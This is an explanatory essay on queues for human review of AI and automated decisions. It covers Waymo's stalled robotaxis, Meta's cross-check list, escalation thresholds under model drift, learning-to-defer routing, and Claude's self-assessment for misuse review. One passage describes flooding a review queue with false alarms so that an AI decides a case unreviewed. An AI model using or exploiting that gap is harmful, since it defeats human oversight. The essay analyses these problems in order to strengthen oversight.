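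San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure must refer to stops, since there weren't that many cars. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut.

City dispatchers who wanted a car moved had to call Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which had its own queue. They called 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The power cut had overloaded both the staff who respond to the cars and the staff who answer complaints about them, which made the hotline much less useful as a backup.

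Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. More remote assistants would have helped, but Waymo declined to tell the city how many it has for each car, so outsiders can't estimate how many more it needed. The order in which assistants took requests may also have mattered. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helping a car at the back achieves nothing until the one at the front has moved. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests can make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would, but says this is speculation.

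Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. On 20 December, such an alert might have let it act before the backlog had lasted almost an hour. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that the cars there ask less often. That is sensible if the assistants were nearly always confirming what the car already planned to do. To judge that, we would need to know how often an assistant told a car not to go, which Waymo's accounts of the power cut don't include. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that total includes crossings that an assistant had approved.

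### When the AI itself gets worse

Waymo's cars apparently judged most intersections well but asked for human help too often. The problem is harder when a company's AI starts making more mistakes, for example because users' slang or attackers' methods have changed. Wang and Rachev call this *reliability drift* in *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026). The cautious response is to send more cases to human reviewers, but their queue may already be full.

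In Wang and Rachev's mathematical model, the AI gives each case a risk score s between 0 and 1. The system then either lets the AI decide or escalates the case to a person, using this rule:

escalate if: expected cost of an AI error ≥ cost of a review + shadow price

The *shadow price* is the extra future loss from making the queue one case longer, which delays other cases. It rises as the queue grows, so a busy system should escalate only the riskier cases. Drift makes AI errors more harmful, which lowers the risk threshold for escalation. It also raises the shadow price, because more escalations are on the way, and this raises the threshold. Wang and Rachev's policy sends more cases to people during drift only if the first effect is larger, which they assume.

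Their simulation has ten cases arriving a minute and five reviewers who each decide 1.2 a minute, or six in total (the paper says 7.5, apparently by mistake). An AI error costs 50s² in normal times and 100s² during drift, and a review costs 2. Choosing two values for the shadow price by hand shows how the rule behaves:

| Shadow price | Normal: escalate scores above | Cases a minute | Drift: escalate scores above | Cases a minute |
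|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 6.6 | 0.14 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 0.28 | 4.6 |

If the system ignores delay, it overloads the reviewers even in normal times. With a shadow price of 6, they can keep up during drift, but only because the AI decides cases scoring between 0.14 and 0.28 that a person would ideally have reviewed.

A company may decide that some cases are too risky for the AI to decide alone. If these cases arrive faster, on average over the long run, than reviewers can handle them, the backlog will keep growing whatever escalation threshold the company sets, unless it lets the AI decide some of them. To avoid that, the company must hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases, as Waymo did when it suspended rides.

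A backlog can still build up when the average load is below capacity. Suppose people must review four cases a minute in normal times and eight during drift, and drift is present 20% of the time. The average is 4.8, below the capacity of six, but the backlog grows by two cases a minute while drift lasts. In the simulation, a spell of drift lasts five minutes on average and adds ten cases, but Wang and Rachev note that retraining a model can take hours or weeks. A day of drift would add 2,880 cases, and the reviewers would need another day to clear them.

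Wang and Rachev report that their adaptive policy cut total costs by 55% compared with a fixed threshold. But that fixed threshold seems to have been a poor choice, because it left the reviewers almost idle, with an average of 0.22 cases waiting or under review. If the reported costs are per minute, as they appear to be, a fixed threshold of 0.30 would have cost about 23 (12.5 for AI errors, 8.4 for reviews and 2.2 for delay), compared with the reported 26 for the adaptive policy and 58 for the original fixed threshold. This doesn't undermine the reasoning behind the adaptive rule, but the simulation is weak evidence that an adaptive threshold saves much.

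The model also assumes that reviewers never tire or make mistakes, that any of them can decide any case, and that the system detects drift as soon as it begins. It further assumes that higher scores still mean higher risk during drift. If a new slang term for a weapon gives a dangerous message a score of 0.05, a reviewer still won't see it when the threshold drops from 0.20 to 0.14.

Raising the threshold when the queue is long creates two problems regardless of these assumptions. The same message might reach a person on a quiet Tuesday but not on a busy Saturday. Someone who understood the policy could also flood the queue with false alarms so that the AI, rather than a person, would decide the case they cared about. A firm limit on what the AI may decide alone protects the most dangerous cases from both problems, provided the AI scores them correctly.

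### On-call specialists, distant teams and safe defaults

A specialist on call at home costs far less than one at a desk. If the Polish speaker can start reading within half an hour of a phone call, the 63-hour weekend gap almost disappears. Waymo has such a reserve for major incidents, with more than 100 experts available at any hour to support its incident managers.

On-call cover works only while cases are rare. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* reports a fourfold rise in on-call work between 2006 and 2020. A specialist who gets five calls a night is in effect working a night shift, possibly after a full day. On-call cover also depends on first-tier reviewers recognising that a case needs a specialist and being willing to wake one. Hospital staff hesitate to call even rapid response teams that are already on duty, so a company would do better to have the software phone the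 Polish speaker about every serious Polish-language case.

Follow-the-sun coverage removes the need for night shifts. Teams in Dublin, San Francisco and Singapore, for example, can each work their own daytime and pass the queue westwards. A seat still needs 5.4 people, but with fewer than two per city, one holiday can leave a gap in a rare specialty. The bigger limitation is that the three cities' weekends nearly coincide. Unless somebody works on Saturday and Sunday, roughly 48 hours a week stay uncovered, and Kolic and colleagues found the worst responses at weekends.

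Using distant reviewers can also cause problems. Senator Markey's office, which investigated remote assistance for driverless cars in the US, found that only Waymo uses assistants overseas, in the Philippines, and objected on grounds of safety, security and privacy. A delayed signal matters much less when reading a conversation than when advising a car in traffic, but the privacy objection applies to both. Aquino and colleagues report professional guidance that remote radiologists should have the patient's full record and an easy way to talk to the treating doctor. A distant reviewer of conversations would similarly need the whole conversation and a direct line to whoever can call the police.

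Some work can wait for the specialists. Aquino and colleagues recommend leaving non-urgent scans until the daytime, and Vollam and colleagues want hospitals to move patients out of intensive care before 16:00 where they can. Keeping a patient in intensive care overnight is a *safe default*, the action a system takes when nobody is available to decide. However, another patient may need the bed.

Stopping is the obvious default for a driverless car, and it is cautious for one car in a quiet street, but it is dangerous when dozens of cars block an ambulance's path. Smith argues that a car awaiting help should either keep driving safely or reach a safe resting place. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation. The default must also work when cars can't reach their assistants, as would have happened if the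 power cut had taken down the mobile networks that connect them.

An AI chat service could pause a flagged account until a reviewer has read the conversation. On the earlier figures, about 99 in 100 flagged users are harmless. A 25-minute pause would annoy them, but a 63-hour pause would feel like a ban, so a default that is reasonable on Tuesday morning may be too harsh on Friday night. A milder default would keep the conversation open but have the chatbot refuse to help with anything that could be part of an attack. Neither default protects the supervisor in the Polish case, because the man already knows where the supervisor parks. Only a person can decide whether to warn the supervisor or call the police, so someone has to wake the Polish speaker.

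## Who gets to skip the queue, and which cases do reviewers avoid?

Even with enough qualified reviewers on duty, a case can wait a long time because reviewers take others first. *Queue-jumping* is when a case goes ahead because of who sent it or how someone labelled it. Case-picking, where reviewers choose among the waiting cases, can delay the same case. A rule that stops doctors from calling every scan urgent won't stop a radiologist from leaving the tedious scans until last.

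### Priority moves the delay to someone else

In the queue described earlier, 10 cases arrive an hour, the reviewer can decide 12, and the mean wait is 25 minutes. Suppose some cases now carry a priority label. The reviewer always takes these first, but finishes any review already under way.

A new priority case may have to wait for the current review to end. The reviewer is busy 83% of the time, and a review in progress has five minutes left on average, so this part of the wait averages 4.17 minutes. The case also waits for any priority cases ahead of it. If priority cases take up a share r of the reviewer's time, Little's law puts this second part at r times the priority wait:

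priority wait = 4.17 + r × priority wait = 4.17 ÷ (1 − r)

The mean over all cases stays at 25 minutes if priority cases take as long to review as others, which fixes the wait for the rest:

| Share of cases with priority | Priority wait | Ordinary wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 25% | 5.3 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 50% | 7.1 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 90% | 17 minutes | 100 minutes |
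| 100% | 25 minutes | – |

Both waits get longer as the label spreads. The mean doesn't move, because more cases are in the faster group.

The label also becomes more tempting as more cases get it. It saves a case 23 minutes when 10% of cases have it, and 36 minutes when 50% do. In a hospital where doctors decide which of their own scan requests are urgent, a doctor who uses the label sparingly will see their patients fall further behind as colleagues use it more freely. That gives the doctor a growing reason to use it more too. If every request is marked urgent, a patient with a suspected stroke waits 25 minutes, the same as a patient with a sore knee.

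A wider label does less harm if it includes more of the dangerous cases. Suppose the label covers 10% of the queue and includes 80% of the dangerous cases. Dangerous cases then wait nine minutes on average. If the label covers half the queue but still includes only 80% of the dangerous cases, their average wait rises to 14 minutes. The wider label would have to include about 95% of them to keep the average wait at nine minutes.

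Giving some cases priority can also hide a staff shortage from the people who send them, who are the ones best placed to complain about it. At 11.5 arrivals an hour, the mean wait is nearly two hours, but if a tenth of cases have priority, those cases wait about five minutes.

### Meta's list of protected accounts

Meta began the programme now called *cross-check* in 2013. When its systems flag a post on Facebook or Instagram as breaking the rules, Meta normally acts on the flag straight away. Posts from accounts on the cross-check list stay up while people review them again. After the Wall Street Journal exposed the programme in 2021, Meta asked for advice from the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its content decisions. The board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022) is the main public account of how the queue worked.

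Cross-check had a second route that covered all users. Software picked out posts that seemed to have been flagged by mistake and queued them for another review. But the same regional reviewers handled both routes and had to deal with the listed accounts first. If nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, it dropped out of the queue and Meta applied the original penalty.

Many of those penalties were probably wrong. When reviewers reached ordinary users' posts, they reversed the first decision about 80% of the time in early 2022 and about 70% that spring. The rate would probably have been lower for the posts they never reached, since the software ranked the most likely mistakes higher. For listed accounts, the reversal rate varied between 30% and 90%. If both kinds of post took equally long to review, then at the 30% rate an hour spent on listed accounts would have corrected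 fewer than half as many apparent mistakes as an hour spent on ordinary ones. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it checked whether the reversals were correct, so some of these apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes.

Accounts on Meta's list for extra review didn't get quick decisions. Meta's target for the first extra review was 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. Final decisions took more than five days on average overall, about 12 days for posts from the United States, and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post stayed in the queue for 222 days. Posts stayed visible while they waited, so users who had broken the rules benefited from the delay. Meta told the Oversight Board that posts get most of their views soon after they are published, so correctly removing a post on the fifth day comes too late to prevent most of the harm.

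Meta said the backlog consisted of posts it had judged likely to be of low severity. That doesn't fit the case of the Brazilian footballer Neymar, who, according to press reports cited by the Board, posted intimate images of another person without consent. The video stayed up for over a day and drew 56 million views. Meta blamed the backlog. It eventually removed the content but didn't apply its normal penalty of disabling the account. It later announced a streaming deal with Neymar, though the Board doesn't show that the deal was connected to the penalty decision.

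### One "no" was enough

A listed account's post could go through up to five reviews, and it stayed up for good as soon as any reviewer found no violation. This rule strongly favours the person who posted. Suppose each extra reviewer wrongly clears 10% of the posts that break the rules and wrongly finds a violation in 20% of the innocent ones. If two extra reviewers must both find a violation before a post comes down, 19% of the violating posts stay up and only 4% of the innocent ones come down. With a majority vote among three reviewers, 3% of the violating posts stay up and 10% of the innocent ones come down.

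These figures assume that reviewers make independent mistakes, which was unlikely in cross-check. The regional team knew the language but couldn't order a removal. The Early Response Team, the first team that could, had no language or regional expertise and relied on the regional team's translations. If a regional reviewer misunderstood a phrase, the more senior reviewer would probably repeat the error.

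*Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes Meta's Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case back for further reviews until most reviewers agree. The number of reviews depends on factors such as how many people have seen the post and how much harm it could do, so a viral post from a little-known user can also get extra reviews.

### Getting onto the list

Before September 2020, most Meta employees could add an account to the list. Since then, any employee has been able to request an addition, but only a designated group can make one. By October 2021, the list held about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages.

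Some of Meta's criteria for the list were commercial. An account could qualify through its advertising spending, and Meta also considered the seniority of the executives who would have to deal with a mistaken removal. Its highest sensitivity tag meant a complaint would reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. The United States and Canada accounted for 9% of Facebook's monthly users, 20% of the listed entities and 42% of the posts reviewed through the list. Meta had a team to make sure that eligible government officials were on it, but no comparable system for finding journalists or human rights defenders. They were added only if an employee who knew their country decided to add them.

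There is a reasonable case for some kind of list. Meta told the Board that it tried to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily, and it can't review everything twice. Wrongly removing a health ministry's post during a flood harms far more people than wrongly removing a holiday photo, and some dissidents need protection from opponents who report their posts in bulk. But a large following multiplies the harm when a post does break the rules, which makes it a poor reason to leave the post up while it waits for a quick review. The Board recommended that Meta remove or hide posts that look severely harmful while they are being reviewed, and Meta replied that it already removed some of the most severe ones.

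### What Meta changed

The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* says that Meta had cleared the backlog for listed accounts. For 90% of the cases created in the first half of 2023, resolution time fell by 96% compared with the previous six months. A cut of that size would reduce a five-day wait to about five hours. However, the figure could leave out the slowest 10% of cases, which most need watching.

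It is unclear whether Meta cleared the backlog by having people decide cases faster or by letting cases time out, which can shorten a queue without anyone reading them. Meta had said it would explore letting listed accounts' cases time out during surges, as ordinary users' cases already did.

Meta agreed to audit most of the list every year, but it refused to mark protected accounts publicly or let people apply to join. It argued that public marks would attract attackers and false reports, and that applicants would try to game the system. These are real risks, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking who benefits. Even the Board waited almost five months for information about the list, and what it received didn't include names. About a quarter of the Instagram accounts on the list had no stated country and weren't classed as either civic figures or business partners, so the Board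 couldn't tell what kind of people held them.

Towards the end of 2024, Meta began to widen cross-check and moved its regional teams to the final layer of review. People who know the region now take part in the last decision, which should reduce the mismatch between expertise and authority. But the move left those teams with no capacity to look regularly for new people to protect. Civil society groups can suggest names through Meta's staff, though Meta has declined to publish how many accounts have been added to the list this way.

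Rijo (2026), in *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025*, reports that the list grew from 13,500 US accounts in 2020 to 799,000 by 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he had not seen the list. Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem* reports that, in testimony shown to a New Mexico jury, he disputed that the list undercuts Meta's public statements that it removes violating content without exception.

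A longer list needn't mean longer waits if Meta hired reviewers at the same pace, or if most of the new accounts rarely post anything that its systems flag. The share of reviewers' time that listed accounts take up (r in the formula above) would be more useful to know than the length of the list. Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says that Meta consulted the Board in March 2025 about extending cross-check to more users and then invested further in Dynamic Multi Review. Expanding Dynamic Multi Review seems better than lengthening the list, because users don't have to be on a list to benefit.

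### Trusted flaggers, executives and the press

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give priority to reports of illegal content from *trusted flaggers*, organisations that a national authority has recognised as experts in a particular kind of illegal content. The authority can withdraw the status from an organisation that sends too many poor reports.

Suppose 90% of a trusted flagger's reports are correct, compared with 10% of the public's. A reviewer will find nine times as many violations by reading the flagger's reports first. But accurate reports aren't always urgent. A correct report of a fake handbag can wait until Monday, while a report from the public of a planned attack can't, even if nine in ten such reports are wrong. Trusted flaggers should go ahead of other people who report the same kind of harm, and an urgent threat should go ahead of both.

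Publicity can also move a case forward. The Oversight Board notes that Meta recognised several of its mistakes only after the Board raised them. In one, several human reviewers had wrongly decided against an Indigenous artist whose work opposed hatred. In the second quarter of 2023, users submitted nearly 100,000 cases to the Board, which published six decisions. In three of these, Meta had reversed itself once the Board brought the post to its attention. The cases the Board chose seem to have received a more careful reading than they had in the ordinary queue.

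Such informal routes can be valuable. The emails that reached Sam Altman in March 2025 warned OpenAI of a danger it wasn't monitoring for. But these routes favour people who know an executive or can interest a journalist. In the Polish case, no one outside the company would ask for the conversation to be reviewed first.

### Why would a reviewer avoid a case?

Some cases are upsetting, and others are long or likely to end in an argument with a manager. If the employer counts closed cases, taking a hard case also lowers the reviewer's score.

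Suppose that two reviewers share a queue in which 15 easy cases and three hard ones arrive every hour. An easy case takes two minutes and a hard one 20. Dora takes only the easy cases, which fill half of each hour, and Emil takes the hard ones, which fill all of it. If the company pays per case, Dora earns five times as much as Emil for half the working time. Because Emil has no spare time, the backlog of hard cases will grow without limit if cases arrive at random, even though the two reviewers together are busy only 75% of the time. Radiologists who earned the same fee for a simple X-ray as for a complex MRI scan would have the same incentive to choose easy cases.

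Closure figures can be hard to interpret, and a manager would probably favour the faster reviewer even if the slower one had harder cases. Banstola and colleagues recorded how long tickets took when analysts at a university security centre used an AI assistant. One analyst closed 39 tickets with a median time of 7.6 minutes, and another closed 19 with a median of 20.6 minutes. The slower analyst had estimated that, without the assistant, a routine ticket took 8 minutes and a complex one 20 to 30. This analyst may have been slow, may have been interrupted while the clock kept running, or may have used the assistant mostly for complex tickets.

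Analysts there could choose which tickets to work on with the assistant. Banstola and colleagues warn that they may have avoided using it on tickets they thought too unusual. If so, the estimated time savings apply mainly to ordinary tickets. The study did not observe this avoidance, and analysts could still investigate a ticket by hand without the assistant.

Analysts can also avoid whole classes of alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite earlier research in which analysts who faced constant false alarms wrote rules to suppress entire groups of alerts, or skimmed the list and relied on the software's severity scores. These habits may be the only way to get through a shift, but they are more dangerous than leaving one alert for a colleague. Suppressed alerts are no longer in the queue for anyone to review, and an attacker who triggers only low-severity alerts may escape notice.

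### When choosing helps

Picking the quick cases first can be good for the queue as a whole. In the earlier example of a single reviewer with 10 arrivals an hour, the average review still takes five minutes if five in six cases take exactly two minutes and the rest take exactly 20.

| | Easy cases wait | Hard cases wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 35 minutes | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
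| Easy cases first | 8 minutes | 48 minutes | 15 minutes |

Taking the easy cases first cuts the mean wait by more than half, but each hard case waits 13 minutes longer. The average wait for dangerous cases also falls, unless more than two-thirds of them are hard. That might well be true in a queue of conversations, since an ambiguous threat in a foreign language takes longer to judge than an obvious joke. A company could check by comparing review times for the cases that proved dangerous with those for the rest.

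This benefit depends on the reviewer choosing quickly and coming back for the hard cases. If the reviewer in the original queue spent 30 seconds looking through the list before each case, the average case would take five and a half minutes instead of five, and the mean wait would rise from 25 minutes to about 60. Choosing would be worthwhile only if it saved at least that half-minute elsewhere.

A better argument for letting reviewers choose their cases is that they may know which ones suit them, as when a Polish speaker claims the misrouted Polish conversation. Local knowledge also helped at the university, where the assistant was uncertain about 40 tickets and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. In 15 of the 26, the same rule had flagged a kind of network tunnel that students often set up on their own devices. An analyst who knows this can decide such a ticket with more confidence than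 a newcomer, although they could mistake an intruder's tunnel for a student's. Software can also match cases to reviewers, but only if the relevant knowledge is on record.

### Rules that keep the benefit

One rule is to limit how much of the queue can have priority. If each hospital department could mark only 10% of its scans as urgent, its doctors would have to compare their own patients with one another, which they are well placed to do. A fixed limit would be dangerous after a motorway crash, so doctors should be able to exceed it by giving a reason that someone reads later. The Oversight Board also suggested reserving some of the most skilled reviewers' time for ordinary users' posts, which protects those users even when the priority list keeps growing.

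An age limit does the same for cases that reviewers avoid. For example, reviewers might choose their own cases until one has waited an hour, when the next available qualified reviewer must take it. With 10 arrivals an hour and cases taken in order, about 11% wait that long, so reviewers would still choose most of their cases. At 11.5 an hour, 58% do, so reviewers would spend most of their time on overdue cases and have much less choice. Reaching the limit must lead to a review. Meta's two-to-four-day limit for ordinary users instead led to a penalty that nobody had checked.

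Reviewers could also record why they skipped a case by choosing a reason from a short list, such as "wrong language", "outside my expertise" or "too distressing today". The last should be acceptable, because a reviewer who has just read three suicide notes may judge a fourth badly. If five people in a row skip a Polish conversation because of its language, the software should stop offering it to whoever is free and send it to someone who reads Polish.

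## How should cases be matched to reviewers?

Sending a skipped Polish conversation to someone who reads Polish is an easy decision. It gets harder when several reviewers could handle a case, the best of them is busy, and other cases need that person too. The routing system should then look for the assignment of cases to reviewers with the lowest total cost, where each case adds:

cost = chance of a wrong decision × harm of a wrong decision + cost of the delay

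Both the chance of a wrong decision and the delay depend on who reviews the case. If reviewers had unlimited time, the software could choose the reviewer with the best balance of accuracy and delay for each case separately. But reviewers' hours are limited, so assigning someone a case leaves them less time for other cases.

### The better reviewer isn't always the right one

Suppose that two reviewers, A and B, have these error rates:

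| | Medical cases | Fraud cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 12% |
| Difference | 25 points | 2 points |

Suppose a medical case and a fraud case arrive, and reviewers A and B each have time for one. If A takes the medical case and B the fraud case, the expected number of errors is 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17. If they swap, it is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. A is better at both kinds of case but prevents far more errors on medical cases, so A has what economists call a comparative advantage in them.

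Which case A should take also depends on how harmful each error is. A should take the fraud case only if a wrong fraud decision is more than 12.5 times as harmful as a wrong medical one (0.25 ÷ 0.02). Review times can change the assignment too. Suppose that only A is short of time, and that A needs 30 minutes for a medical case and two minutes for a fraud case. In half an hour, A could prevent 0.25 expected errors by taking one medical case from B, or 0.30 by taking 15 fraud cases, so A should take the fraud cases.

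If every case takes equally long, the same reasoning applies to a whole day's work. Suppose that 100 cases of each kind arrive, A has time for 60, and B takes the other 140:

| A's 60 cases | Expected errors a day |
|---|---|
| All medical | 27 |
| Half medical, half fraud | 34 |
| All fraud | 41 |

These figures also help a manager decide what to spend money on. Giving A time for one more medical case would prevent a quarter of an error. Training that cut B's error rate on medical cases from 30% to 20% would prevent four errors a day, as many as giving A time for 16 more cases.

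Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best assignment has a simple form when each reviewer must get a fixed share of the cases. Each reviewer's time has a shadow price, and every case goes to the reviewer with the highest value of:

expected accuracy on this case − shadow price of the reviewer's time

In the example, if B's time has a price of zero, the software sends all medical cases to A and all fraud cases to B at any price for A's time between 0.02 and 0.25. When A can't take every medical case, the price of A's time settles at 0.25. The two reviewers then tie on medical cases, so the software can split those between them.

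In a real routing system, no one knows in advance how much to subtract from each reviewer's estimated accuracy to keep their share of cases on target. Wu and colleagues' software approximates this penalty with a running tally for each reviewer. If A should get 30% of the cases, each case sent to A adds 0.7 to A's tally, and each case sent to someone else subtracts 0.3, down to a minimum of zero. The software subtracts a multiple of the tally from A's estimated accuracy, so after a busy spell A gets only the cases where A's advantage is large.

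The software also has to estimate how accurate each reviewer is on each kind of case. About 20 decisions by each reviewer would be enough to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 30%, but telling 10% from 12% would take about 2,000. If two reviewers are almost equally accurate, choosing the worse one does little harm.

An overall accuracy score is a poor substitute for these estimates. Wu and colleagues compared two language models on multiple-choice questions. One got 47% right and the other 32%, but the weaker model did better on college chemistry.

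They tested their method on simulated agents, machine-learning classifiers, language models and records of real people's annotations, and it beat a policy that assigned cases at random in the same proportions. That is a weak comparison, because companies can already route cases by language or type of harm. It is unclear how much a learned rule would add to these simple ones. The method also assumes that the right answer becomes known after each decision, which an AI company can't count on.

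### One shared queue or several specialist ones?

The other part of the cost is delay. Suppose that A and B each have a queue like the one described earlier, where 10 cases arrive an hour, the reviewer can decide 12, and the mean wait is 25 minutes. About 23% of the time, one reviewer has nothing to do while a case waits for the other. If the queues merge and whoever is free takes the next case, this can't happen:

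mean wait = chance that both are busy ÷ (24 − 20) = 0.758 ÷ 4 = 0.189 hours, or 11 minutes

The chance that both reviewers are busy is 2u² ÷ (1 + u), where u is their utilisation of 0.833.

Merging the queues shortens the wait but causes more errors if the reviewers have different skills. When A reviews the medical cases and B reviews the fraud cases, together they make 1.7 errors an hour. In a merged queue, each reviews half of each kind of case, and together they make 2.85. For the 20 cases that arrive in an hour, merging saves a total of about 4.5 hours of waiting and causes 1.15 more errors. It is worthwhile only if an error does less harm than delaying one case by about four hours.

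A one-way arrangement suits these two reviewers better. A takes a fraud case whenever no medical case is waiting, but B never takes a medical one. This shortens the fraud queue. It also slightly reduces errors, because A is a little better than B at fraud cases. The drawback is that a medical case will sometimes have to wait while A finishes a fraud case.

Merging can even lengthen the average wait if one queue holds quick cases and the other slow ones. Suppose one reviewer gets 25 cases an hour that take two minutes on average, and another gets 2.5 an hour that take 20. Under the same assumptions as before, the quick cases wait 10 minutes and the slow ones 100, which averages 18 minutes over all cases. In a merged queue, every case waits about 24 minutes, because the many quick cases wait behind the few slow ones.

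The best candidates for merging are queues with the same kind of case and equally skilled reviewers. If a company has one Polish-speaking reviewer in each of two offices, the two reviewers should probably share one queue.

### An emergency department that split its queue

In practice, separate queues can be faster than a shared one even among people who do the same work. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2015) studied a hospital emergency department that switched from a shared queue to separate ones. The switch took place in one part of the department in August 2008, according to a 2013 working paper version of the study. Until then, patients waited in a shared queue and got a doctor only once they had a bed. Afterwards, staff assigned each patient to a doctor during the first assessment, and each doctor managed their own group of beds.

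Patients' stays became 17% shorter and their waits 9% shorter, relative to a control group. For an average patient of medium severity, the stay fell by 39 minutes but the wait by only four, so most of the time was saved during treatment. Interviews and observations suggested that doctors felt more responsible for their patients and beds. A doctor whose own patients are in the waiting room has a reason to chase a late scan result and free a bed.

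The working paper also points to *social loafing*, people's tendency to make less effort when a group shares the work. Emergency doctors often stop receiving new patients an hour or two before their shift ends. A doctor who slows down just before that point leaves the next patient to a colleague if the queue is shared, but with separate queues the patient is already assigned to that doctor, so slowing down doesn't avoid the work.

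The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since in the working paper stays fell by only 10%, or 32 minutes. All the data come from one hospital, and the timing of its switch wasn't random. Song and colleagues also checked whether doctors had saved time by providing less or worse care, and concluded that this did not explain the result.

Reviewers of conversations may have less time to save than emergency doctors, who can hurry other people along. If a reviewer only has to read and decide, the main thing they can speed up is their own reading. But some cases also need a translator, a manager's approval or a call to the police. Someone responsible for the case could speed these up, much as naming one reviewer cut delays in Meta's trial.

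A modest gain from ownership can make up for the longer queues. In the example with two queues of 10 cases an hour, separate queues would take no longer than the merged one to get a case from arrival to decision if the average review took 4.4 minutes instead of five. That would be a real gain only if reviewers saved the 36 seconds without reading less.

A company could get some of both benefits by giving every case a named owner on arrival and moving it to a free colleague with the same skills if the owner hasn't opened it within, say, ten minutes.

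### Learning to defer

The AI could also decide a case itself instead of leaving it to a reviewer. *Learning to defer* is a branch of machine learning that trains software to choose whether an AI or a person decides each case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

The simplest version has one AI and one expert. A tempting shortcut is to send the expert every case on which the AI is unsure, but this fails when the expert would do no better. Suppose that an AI has a 60% chance of interpreting a Polish idiom correctly, and a reviewer who relies on a machine translation has a 50% chance. Handing the case over would make a mistake more likely. The software should defer only if:

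AI's chance of error × harm > expert's chance of error × harm + cost of the review

Early methods train the AI and the deferral rule together, which lets the AI concentrate on cases that the expert finds difficult. Later methods learn a deferral rule for an AI that has already been trained. Both learn from past cases with known answers.

When there are several experts, the software also has to choose among them. In one common design, the already trained AI is treated as another expert, and a routing function picks the expert with the lowest expected loss on each case. The loss can combine a penalty for a wrong answer with a fixed amount for the expert's time.

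Training such a router normally requires every expert's answer to every training case. For 20 reviewers and 10,000 cases, at five minutes per answer, that would take about 16,700 hours. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs fewer answers. The method keeps a set of possible routing rules and drops those that perform clearly worse than the best one. For each training case, it picks one expert and is more likely to request that expert's answer if the remaining rules disagree about how suitable the expert is, because the answer would add little information if they agreed. It gives extra weight to answers it was unlikely to request, which keeps its estimates unbiased.

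DeSalvo and colleagues' method matched the accuracy of standard training on several classification datasets with less than 40% of the queries. But they define an expert as a mathematical function that gives an answer on request, and their main example of a costly expert is a large language model. Human reviewers are less consistent, so training with them might take more queries. The theoretical limit on the number of queries assumes that at least one expert is right on every case, which wouldn't hold for the Polish conversation if nobody on the list read Polish.

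A router that considers only accuracy and price may send nearly every case to the best expert. Alves and colleagues address this in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) by setting a separate workload limit for each expert. Their method estimates from past data how often each expert makes mistakes, then looks for the cheapest set of assignments within those limits. Because it makes the estimates in advance, it could keep sending cases to a reviewer whose judgment has since worsened. By contrast, Wu and colleagues' software keeps updating its estimates.

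A daily limit still doesn't account for the queue's current length. Saketos and colleagues do so by comparing the expected harm of accepting the AI's answer with the harm of lengthening the queue. Suppose a wrong answer does 100 units of harm, and adding a case does 10 units when the queue is empty and 40 when it is long. With an empty queue, the system then defers any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right, and with a long queue that threshold falls to 60%.

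To apply this rule, the system needs an estimate of how often the AI is right when it seems confident. It can measure confidence by asking the AI the same question several times and counting how many answers agree. But only an expert review can show whether an answer was right. If the AI happens to get its first few answers on one kind of case right, the system may overestimate the AI's accuracy and stop sending those cases to experts, whose reviews would have corrected the estimate.

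Saketos and colleagues assume that an AI has the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. For a run of 50,000 cases, their formula gives an accuracy of only 27% if the AI was right in all 10 reviews, and 88% if it was right in all 100. The system therefore sends many cases to experts at first and fewer as evidence builds up.

The tests used invented cases and three sets of mathematics and medical questions answered by Qwen language models. Taking account of the queue made no difference when experts could clear each case before the next one arrived, but it made a large difference when they couldn't. The experts were simulated and always right. The model also assumes that the AI's accuracy at each confidence level never changes, so it doesn't account for reliability drift.

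These methods show how to use scarce experts efficiently, but there is much less evidence that they work with human reviewers. Of the four, only Wu and colleagues' tests clearly included decisions by real people, and those decisions came from existing records. Reviewers might behave differently once they know software is measuring their mistakes and choosing their cases.

### When an AI sets the priorities

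Cases have to be selected before any of these rules can assign them to a reviewer. At Anthropic, the chatbot Claude does part of the selection. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company adds a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the user's request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused it. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

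The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has just processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more words. The kind of harm could help a router choose a specialist. The assessment doesn't include the language or expertise the reviewer needs, so the router would have to get that information elsewhere.

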